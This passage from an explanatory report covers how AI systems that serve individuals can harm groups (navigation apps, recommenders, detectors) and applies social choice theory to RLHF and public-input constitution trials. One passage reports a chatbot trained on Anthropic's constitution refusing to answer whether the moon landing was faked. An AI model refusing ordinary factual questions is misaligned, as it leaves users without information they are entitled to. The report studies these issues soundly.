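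The simulated apps planned routes for typical traffic, not live conditions. Live data might spread drivers out better, but Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that the real effects are larger than in the simulation, because apps and drivers keep responding to each other.

TomTom's eco-routing followed the same pattern as the others. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* explains the problem in describing Google's version, which minimises each driver's own emissions. If enough drivers take the same "green" road, they create a jam, and cars in a jam emit more per mile. Giving the app a better goal, such as lower emissions, doesn't help much if it still optimises each trip separately.

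Google's earlier simulation had more favourable results. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) estimated that drivers in Salt Lake City who followed the app saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their emissions. But the simulation was of light pandemic traffic, when drivers delay each other least. The researchers expected larger effects in heavier traffic, though the results from Rome give reason to doubt this once most drivers use an app.

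Google has since tested a more collective approach on real roads, in a six-month experiment in ten large US cities described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). Engineers picked about 100 congested road segments in each city. On some days, the app steered drivers away from these segments if another route would take a similar time, and on others it worked as usual. Fewer than 2 per cent of trips got a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 per cent across all the roads affected, including those that took the extra cars. Drivers who didn't use the app also benefited.

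These gains are small, but they came from changing very few routes in real traffic. Full coordination might achieve more. In a simulation described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), it cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 per cent, although each driver saved only one to three minutes.

In *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) objects that Google gave some drivers in the experiment slower routes without asking them. Arora and Kreidieh describe the alternatives as similar in travel time but don't report how much time the rerouted drivers lost, so it could have been ten seconds or three minutes. The complaint has some force even if it was ten seconds, because people who ask an app for directions usually assume that it is choosing the best route for them. Google could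 tell drivers about the policy and let them opt out, but those who opted out would often get the faster road.

### Cars that protect their passengers

A conflict between the interests of users and those of everyone else can also discourage people from using a technology at all. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about self-driving cars that face an unavoidable crash. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People generally approved of cars that minimise total deaths and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers even if more people die as a result.

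This resembles the two roads, since everyone wants the other drivers to make the sacrifice. The obvious solution, a law that makes all self-driving cars minimise deaths, could easily do more harm than good, because respondents said they would be only about a third as likely to buy one under such a law. Suppose that human drivers would cause 3,000 deaths a year and that a full switch to self-driving cars would halve this number. If 60 per cent of drivers switch, deaths fall to 2,100. If the law cuts that share to 20 per cent, deaths fall only to 2,700, and the law would have to save another 600 lives in rare crash dilemmas to make up the difference.

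However, the survey answers were about imaginary cars. Real buyers may care more about price, and may never learn how their car would behave in such a crash. The surveys are better evidence of a difference between people's moral views and what they want for themselves than of how much a law would reduce sales.

### When everyone gets the same good ideas

AI can also improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group as about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful (for instance, more publishable) than those by writers who worked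 alone. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories in both AI groups resembled each other more than the unaided stories did.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by accepting the AI's idea, but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. The loss is hard to notice because a reader who enjoys one story has no reason to miss stories that were never written.

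Later experiments only partly support this result. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used the basic model without this training. This suggests that the loss of diversity depends on how developers train the model. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found nearly the opposite of the original result. They showed more than 800 people a mixture of human and AI ideas, then asked for their own. A high share of AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse, but individual ideas were no more creative. People who see an AI idea among several others may treat it as one more example, whereas someone who requests an idea for a story is likely to use it.

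Online shops can cause a loss like this by recommending what similar customers bought. Pedreschi and colleagues cite evidence that this may increase the variety each customer buys while reducing the variety all customers buy together. For example, three readers might each buy two obscure novels that nobody else buys, six titles in all. If the shop then recommends the same two bestsellers to everyone, each reader might buy both, along with only one obscure novel. Each reader now buys three titles instead of two, but the group buys five instead of six. The readers may be happy with this, but three obscure novelists have each lost a sale.

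### Society-centred and social-centred AI

Pedreschi and colleagues propose "society-centred AI" as an addition to human-centred AI. They base it on a feedback loop in which people's choices train a system whose recommendations influence the next choices. They cite a simulation of police software that sends officers to the district with the most predicted crime. The officers discover more crime there because they are present, and their reports lead the software to send them back. The researchers who ran the simulation proposed a correction that makes the software less likely to send officers back to a district as the crimes they discover there enter the data.

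The loop can also narrow people's interests. In a theoretical study that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a recommender that predicted users' tastes perfectly narrowed those tastes fastest, while some randomness in users' choices and a larger range of items slowed the narrowing. So serving each user more accurately may make the problem worse.

They conclude that researchers should study the loop's effects on society as well as on individuals, that this will take new methods, and that technology can't solve the resulting problems without law and politics. A company could measure the variety of what customers buy each time it retrains its system. Outside researchers can't do this now because companies rarely reveal what they recommended or when they retrained their systems.

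Their call to spread control of recommenders across many smaller companies is less convincing, at least for traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues, who include Pedreschi and Pappalardo, expect competition between navigation services to make little difference, because rival apps optimise for similar things and recommend similar roads. In the two-road example, ten competing apps would cause the same jam as a single app.

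Wang, Cooper and Eby argue in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* that developers test chatbots mainly for their effects on individual users, such as false or offensive answers, and assume that society will benefit if each user does. Their "social-centered" approach also examines longer-term effects and effects on groups, institutions and people who never use the system.

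An example from education shows how user testing can miss harm to people who don't use a product. When students began using ChatGPT for their essays, teachers turned to software meant to detect AI writing. OpenAI's own detector caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. Suppose that a chatbot wrote 50 of a college's 200 essays. The detector would flag about 13 of those and 13 or 14 of the other 150, so about half of the accused students would be innocent. The chatbot helped the students who used it but exposed their classmates to false accusations. Early research found that detectors were especially likely to flag people writing in a second language.

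Wang, Cooper and Eby want AI companies to involve social scientists and affected communities before they build a system. Companies would release the system first to the groups it is likely to affect most, and study its effects for years. They suggest that consulting teachers early and releasing a detection tool alongside ChatGPT would have helped schools prepare. But a detector as poor as OpenAI's might only have started the false accusations sooner. Wang, Cooper and Eby accept that their approach would slow AI development, and that companies would still decide which communities to consult.

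They also refuse to combine benefits and harms into one total, since a total can hide who loses. This is a fair objection to averages such as the 45 minutes in Pigou's example. But a company that finds its product helps students and burdens teachers still has to decide whether to release it, and it can't settle that with more detailed evaluation. Society-centred AI has the same gap, because measuring a recommender's effect on variety doesn't determine how much variety a society should want.

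### When individual service does add up

Economists and computer scientists measure the inefficiency of individual choice with the *price of anarchy*, the average travel time when everyone chooses for themselves divided by the best possible average. In the two-road example, it is 60 ÷ 45, or 4/3. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) gives 4/3 as the maximum for any road network where delays rise in a straight line with traffic. The ratio can be much higher where delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road took *x*⁴ hours, the best split would put about 669 drivers on it for 12 minutes each and leave 331 on the wide road for an hour. The average would be 28 minutes instead of 60, but the arrangement would be even less fair.

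However, coordination often achieves little when traffic is light or heavy. With 500 drivers or fewer, the app's advice to take the narrow road is already best for the group. With 10,000 drivers, 1,000 fill the narrow road and the rest take the wide one, so everyone's trip takes an hour. The best plan would save an average of only 1.5 minutes per driver. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy approaches 1 in very light and very heavy traffic for a large class of networks, though not for all. In a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, they calculate that perfect coordination would save only 0.5 per cent in typical traffic. They also cite a study of students' journeys in Singapore that put the upper limit on the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22.

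This is encouraging for services that help one user at a time, but the measure covers only drivers' time, so it would leave out the blocked driveways in Leonia and most of the pollution in Rome.

Outside traffic, serving each user should benefit the group when one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. If a chatbot explains refusal letters to 1,000 claimants, each of them benefits as much as the first. But if it helps parents apply for 20 nursery places, the first parent to use it may gain an advantage, but there are still only 20 places once all the parents use it.

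Personal AI agents, which book, buy and negotiate for their users, could speed up such competition, but they could also coordinate with each other. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports that routes coordinated by language models greatly reduced the worst congestion in a test on New York's road network. But the test compared these routes with those from a standard shortest-path method, which is probably less effective than a modern navigation app.

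*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a few very simple bots changed how a whole group behaved. Bots that sometimes acted at random helped people coordinate, and players who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish ones. But most models treat each artificial agent as independent, and Han and colleagues warn that agents owned by one company may act together. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how such agents behave.

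Suppose that, in the two-road example, one company's agents choose routes for 300 of the 1,000 drivers and minimise those customers' total time, while the other 700 drivers all take the narrow road. The company does best by sending 150 customers down each road. The narrow road then takes 51 minutes, so its customers average 55.5 minutes and everyone else takes 51. No driver's trip takes longer than before, but the company's customers save only half as much time on average as the other drivers, which gives them a reason to leave. A company that served all 1,000 drivers could bring the average down to 45 minutes, but it would decide every morning who takes the slow road.

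## Ways of combining many people's aims, and their limits

A company that routes a thousand drivers for their common benefit has to decide what counts as a benefit, and the drivers won't all agree. Some want the shortest average trip, while others mainly want a guarantee that they won't get the slow road every day. To set a single goal, the company needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice. Different rules can produce different goals from the same preferences, and no rule has every property people might reasonably want.

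### Four rules

*Majority vote* compares two options and picks the one that more people prefer. The *Borda count* uses each person's full ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The option with the most points wins.

Some rules need a number for how well off each person would be under each option. The *sum of welfare* rule picks the option with the highest total. The *priority to the worst off* rule picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Suppose a service can run in two ways, which would give three people the following welfare scores from 0 to 10.

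| | First person | Second person | Third person | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| **Option B** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

A has the higher sum, 18 to 15. A also wins a majority vote, since two of the three people do better under it, and the Borda count always agrees with the majority when there are only two options. If priority goes to the worst off, B wins, because the third person gets 5 instead of 1. More data about these people wouldn't settle which option to choose, because the rules differ in how much weight they give the third person's loss.

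Giving priority to the worst off seems extreme, because it would still pick B if A gave the third person 4.9. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) mentions a compromise called *Nash welfare*, which multiplies the figures instead of adding them. It picks B here, by 125 to 72, but would pick A if A gave the third person 2 instead of 1.

### A majority cycle

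Suppose the city with the welfare tool is considering three arrangements. Under "tool first", the tool decides every claim and caseworkers hear objections. Under "approvals only", the tool can approve claims but passes the rest to a caseworker. Under "no tool", caseworkers decide everything. Taxpayers, claimants and caseworkers each have one vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
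|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxpayers** | Tool first | Approvals only | No tool |
| **Claimants** | Approvals only | No tool | Tool first |
| **Caseworkers** | No tool | Tool first | Approvals only |

Taxpayers want the cheapest arrangement, and claimants don't want a machine to refuse them. Caseworkers would like to decide every claim, but they least want a job that consists mostly of refusing people.

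"Tool first" beats "approvals only" by two votes to one, and "approvals only" beats "no tool" by the same margin. But "no tool" beats "tool first" two to one, because claimants and caseworkers both prefer it. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each group's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

If the city holds two votes in a row, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so the official who sets the agenda can choose the result. The Borda count ends in a tie, because each option gets 3 points.

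Even when every voting rule produces a winner, the winners may differ. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. If the organisers eliminate the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes, C drops out and A beats B by 12 to 11. If they instead compare the options in pairs, the majorities form a cycle, and ignoring the narrowest majority makes B the winner.

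### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could avoid such problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he proved that with more than two options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
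- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose preferences always become the group's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority vote fails the condition of social ordering, and the Borda count fails independence.

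A standard proof starts by defining a *decisive* group as one that always gets its way when its members agree. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

Suppose that taxpayers and claimants are decisive together, and that everyone has the rankings in the table. Both groups prefer "approvals only" to "no tool", so the collective ranking must too. If it also places "tool first" above "no tool", the taxpayers have prevailed alone, because the other two groups prefer "no tool". If it doesn't, "tool first" ranks no higher than "no tool", and so must rank below "approvals only". In that case the claimants have prevailed alone, because the other two groups prefer "tool first" to "approvals only". Independence means that whichever group prevailed will do so on that pair whenever the other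 two oppose it, however anyone ranks the remaining option.

A group that can impose its ranking of one pair of options can also impose its ranking of every other pair. Suppose the taxpayers can impose "tool first" over "no tool", and they rank "no tool" second and "approvals only" last, while everyone else ranks "no tool" at the top. The collective ranking then puts "tool first" above "no tool", because the taxpayers can impose this, and "no tool" above "approvals only", because everyone agrees. It must therefore put "tool first" above "approvals only", even if everyone except the taxpayers disagrees. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the taxpayers are decisive on everything. Repeatedly dividing the decisive group eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

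The theorem means that any rule that meets the other conditions will fail for some possible set of rankings, though not necessarily in every vote.

### Ways round the theorem, and what they cost

One way to avoid Arrow's result is to use comparable welfare figures instead of rankings. Arrow excluded these because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that welfare figures don't avoid the result unless they are comparable between people. Suppose the third person in the first example reports on a scale that runs to 50 instead of 10. Option A now gives that person 5 and B gives 25, so B has the higher total, 35 to 22, although nobody's situation has changed. With a common scale, both adding up welfare and giving priority to the worst off meet Arrow's conditions, restated for welfare figures. However, somebody has to set the scale, and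 people gain by exaggerating.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, defend adding up people's welfare by citing a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group weighs risks as consistently as a rational individual, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must be maximising a weighted sum of their welfare. The theorem does not specify the weights, and people who object morally to adding up welfare can reject the premise that a group should weigh risks in this way.

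Arrow's conditions are also compatible when people's preferences follow a similar enough pattern. Suppose the city is choosing how many days caseworkers have to answer an objection, and everyone has an ideal number and likes others less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority vote then never cycles, and the middle ideal wins. If the three groups want 5, 10 and 30 days, the city chooses 10. But the city can't ensure that people have such preferences. The three arrangements for the tool can also be ordered from most to least automation, but the caseworkers prefer both ends to the middle, which is enough to produce a cycle. When options differ in two or more ways, such as speed and privacy, cycles usually return. Discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the pattern Black described, but not reliably.

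A third way out is to give up independence and use the Borda count, but then an extra option can change the winner. Suppose three of five people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. Then someone adds a reworded copy of Y that everyone likes slightly less than Y. The three now rank X first, Y second and the copy third, while the other two rank Y first, the copy second and X third. With two points for each first place and one for each second, Y gets 7 points and X gets 6, so Y wins although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

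### Pooled ratings as a vote

Developers of chatbots use an aggregation rule whether or not they mean to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices, a *reward model* learns to score answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula gives the chance that a rater prefers answer *x* to answer *y* as

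1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

where *r* is the score. Each answer has one score for everybody, so the formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree for reasons the data don't record, such as their income or how they understood the instructions, the scores rank answers by their Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is how often raters prefer it to another answer picked at random.

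Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model's best-fitting scores rank answers by their real average win rates, assuming unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every answer any score. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, the average win rate they predict for each answer equals its real average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so answers with higher scores must also have higher real win rates.

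If the disagreement is noise and affects all answers equally, the result is harmless, because the Borda count then usually gives the same order as average welfare. The result matters when some people have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and whose users mostly come from richer families. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers the welfare of the richer 80 per cent of students by 1 point and raises that of the other 20 per cent by 10 points. Mentioning it would then raise average welfare by 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons would count against it.

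The Borda count protects against some answers that please a narrow majority and appal everyone else, but critics complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Developers might accept that trade-off, but in ordinary training they don't have to consider it. The WeBuildAI researchers, by contrast, chose their voting rule deliberately.

### What the theorems rule out

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't solve the Pell Grant problem for a developer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average welfare using comparisons alone. The first example shows why. A gives the three people 9, 8 and 1, and two of them prefer it to B. The same two would still prefer A if it gave the three people 6, 6 and 1. The votes would be identical, but A's total would fall from 18 to 13, below B's 15.

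The loss can be large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the worst case by dividing the best possible average welfare by the average that a training method achieves. In their model, welfare runs from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably raters choose the answer that is better for them. At β = 5, a rater picks an answer that is 0.2 better about 73 per cent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least

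(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For some populations, then, even the best method would achieve only about 39 per cent of the possible average. Ordinary training has a worst case about twice as bad as this limit, or worse, when β is large. The gap can become much larger when developers also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do.

*Nash learning from human feedback* nearly reaches the limit. It trains a model whose answers raters prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time, on average. Given the welfare office's cycle, the model would recommend each arrangement a third of the time. That is sensible for a chatbot answering a disputed question, but a city would probably want to pick one arrangement and keep it.

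A single score also can't represent a majority cycle, because scores always form a ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that cycles are the only obstacle to representing majority preferences with a score, and that with three or more raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. The second result assumes that raters' rankings are partly random, but real raters may agree more than this assumption implies. A cycle among bad answers also does little harm.

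More surprisingly, training can override a unanimous preference. In practice, a reward model calculates scores from features of an answer, so it can't adjust each score separately. It may fit the most common comparisons so closely that it gets a rarer one backwards, even if all raters agreed on it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends an earlier proof of this for simple linear models to more flexible ones, including small neural networks. The "voters" can also be principles, so an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher score. The proofs use examples constructed to show that this can happen, so they don't establish how often it does.

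Finally, raters may lie. With three or more possible winners, any rule that always picks a single winner from rankings sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, unless one person's top choice always wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings. Someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4. Using the median would remove the incentive, since it is 6 either way, but the unhappy rater would then have no effect. Another solution is to follow the wishes of one person picked at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by lying under this rule, and that a single model can reproduce its average effects. In the first example, the third person would get their way a third of the time.

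### What developers could do better

Other limits come from how companies collect and use ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are contractors who don't resemble the public, the model learns an unstated combination of the contractors' preferences, not society's. Better recruitment can reduce this problem, but someone must first decide which public the raters should resemble.

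Developers could also record who made each comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can reveal how many people hold each set of preferences, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. Developers could then use a method other than the Borda count. However, giving priority to the worst off requires more information than comparisons provide. Adding 10 to both of the third person's figures in the first example changes neither that person's choices nor the 3-point gap between the sums, but the worst-off person is now better off under A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that only weighted sums give a well-defined target when developers have only comparisons.

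The choice of answers to compare also affects the scores. A chatbot can phrase one answer in a dozen ways, and these near-copies can change the scores of other answers, as the reworded Y did. Developers can largely prevent this by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, provided they have a good measure of resemblance. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference between answers evenly. Real data never cover them that evenly, but developers could bring their data closer to this condition.

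Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a different remedy. They trained a reward model on two sets of ratings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. They then trained a model that gives each answer a range of scores, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The rate fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. This resembles giving priority to the worst off, because an answer must do tolerably well by both standards.

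Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide such decisions, starting with who gives feedback and in what form. For instance, they propose having several people rank the same answers, then combining the rankings with an explicit rule before training. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, make fewer factual mistakes and be more widely accepted. Their paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't test these predictions or recommend a particular rule. Still, developers already combine people's preferences, and a written rule is easier to criticise.

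Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could specify a compromise in which a model maximises total welfare while keeping harm to any person or group below a set limit. If the limit required at least 3 points for everybody in the first example, the model would have to choose B. But they assume the developer knows how each person's welfare depends on the model's choices, which is hard to find out.

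### Several models, or one for each person

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who disagree strongly could have separate AI systems. Developers could divide people in advance, for instance by country, or group them by the feedback they give. This reduces the need for compromise, but it may divide people unnecessarily, and the systems could conflict with each other. It also doesn't work for decisions that bind everyone, which is why the city can't run one welfare tool for taxpayers and another for claimants.

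A developer can also combine several reward models in one service. According to Halpern and colleagues, the service could show users several answers, draft a statement that most groups accept, or vary its answers in proportion to people's views.

Personalisation goes further by estimating what each user prefers, often from just a few choices. It suits matters that concern only the user, such as how long an answer should be. On political questions, it may reinforce what users already believe and narrow the information they see. It also brings back the problem of serving each user in ways that harm others. For example, a doorbell camera that learns its owner's preferences perfectly may send even more alerts about the teenager across the road, without taking the teenager's preferences into account.

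## Trials in which the public sets an AI model's rules

A chatbot with millions of users needs some rules that apply to everyone, even if its developer personalises the rest. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and several outside teams have asked members of the public to propose such rules, vote on them or judge a model's answers. Google DeepMind has tested a related method, in which AI helps groups to agree. Participants have agreed with each other surprisingly often, but the trials have led to only small changes in the models that companies release.

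### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a *constitution*, a written statement of principles. In the original method, Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace some of the human ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters.

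In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked the public to write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

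Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant suggestions, leaving 275 statements.

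To combine the votes, the researchers used Polis to sort participants into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, a measure called *group-aware consensus*. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The larger group had nearly twice as many members, so this is about 83 per cent of all participants. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group scores 0.74.

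The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so the first statement would fail and the second would pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group. Suppose 50 of the 708 participants in the larger group share a religion and reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement still scores 0.93 and enters the constitution.

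The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The larger difference was in harmlessness, where one model would win about 53 of 100 comparisons. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability.

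The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the public's model declined to give opinions more often because of its principles on impartiality. It answered factual questions more readily. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. People may want a chatbot that keeps out of politics, so a developer can't find out which rules they want by copying their political opinions.

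None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (February 2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. Participants also didn't have to say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so that was left to the model.

The trial affected a released product. When Anthropic introduced its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. The public constitution contained 95 ideas, many of which were already in Anthropic's own constitution.

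Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Anthropic calls it "the final authority" on this vision. When Anthropic announced the document in January 2026, it said that publication lets people make informed choices and give useful feedback. Giving feedback on a finished document is a weaker role for the public than proposing and voting on principles.

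### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI suggested eight sets of questions, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice or offer emotional support, but teams could write their own. OpenAI said the results were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

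OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, learned from combining people's views in different ways. One team gave participants tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. Another, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies with support from all sides. More than 72 per cent of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans supported every guideline it produced with US participants, including one on vaccine information. But in each session, a few people felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, and majority voting overruled them.

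Many of the grant-funded teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer who asks only once may train a model on views people no longer hold. Some also found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behave. The teams tested methods but didn't change a model. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems.

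OpenAI published its first full attempt in August 2025. It concerned the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the US. All could read English, but they could write in their own language.

OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

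If the 80 per cent figure counts pairs of answers, it should be compared with the 50 per cent that random guessing would score. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated method, an AI model drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. However, the manual method would be impossible with responses from a million people.

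OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Spec. This process went further than Anthropic's single principle because public disagreement could lead to changes in the rules for OpenAI's main products. However, OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The study also measured agreement with the old rules, so it can't show whether models behaved more as participants wanted after the change. OpenAI has since said it is investing in collective alignment and other forms of public feedback.

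### The Habermas Machine

Participants in these trials mostly gave their views separately. On Polis, they could vote on each other's statements but not argue about them or work out a compromise. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that helps people work out a compromise. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

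The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly recruits from an online research platform. The topics were political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, so participants weren't setting rules for an AI model. But a developer could use the same procedure for that:

1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
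3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements the group sees. Near-copies of a statement can't change the result, as they can with the Borda count.
4. Participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine drafts revised statements, and participants rank them again.

In one experiment, researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were participants whom the researchers had picked at random, trained and offered a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator.

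The evidence that criticism helps is stronger. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine sometimes wrote its statement without using the criticisms. Groups ranked its statements higher when it had used them.

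Participants' own views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and its revised statements gave the minority extra weight. Support for the majority position still grew.

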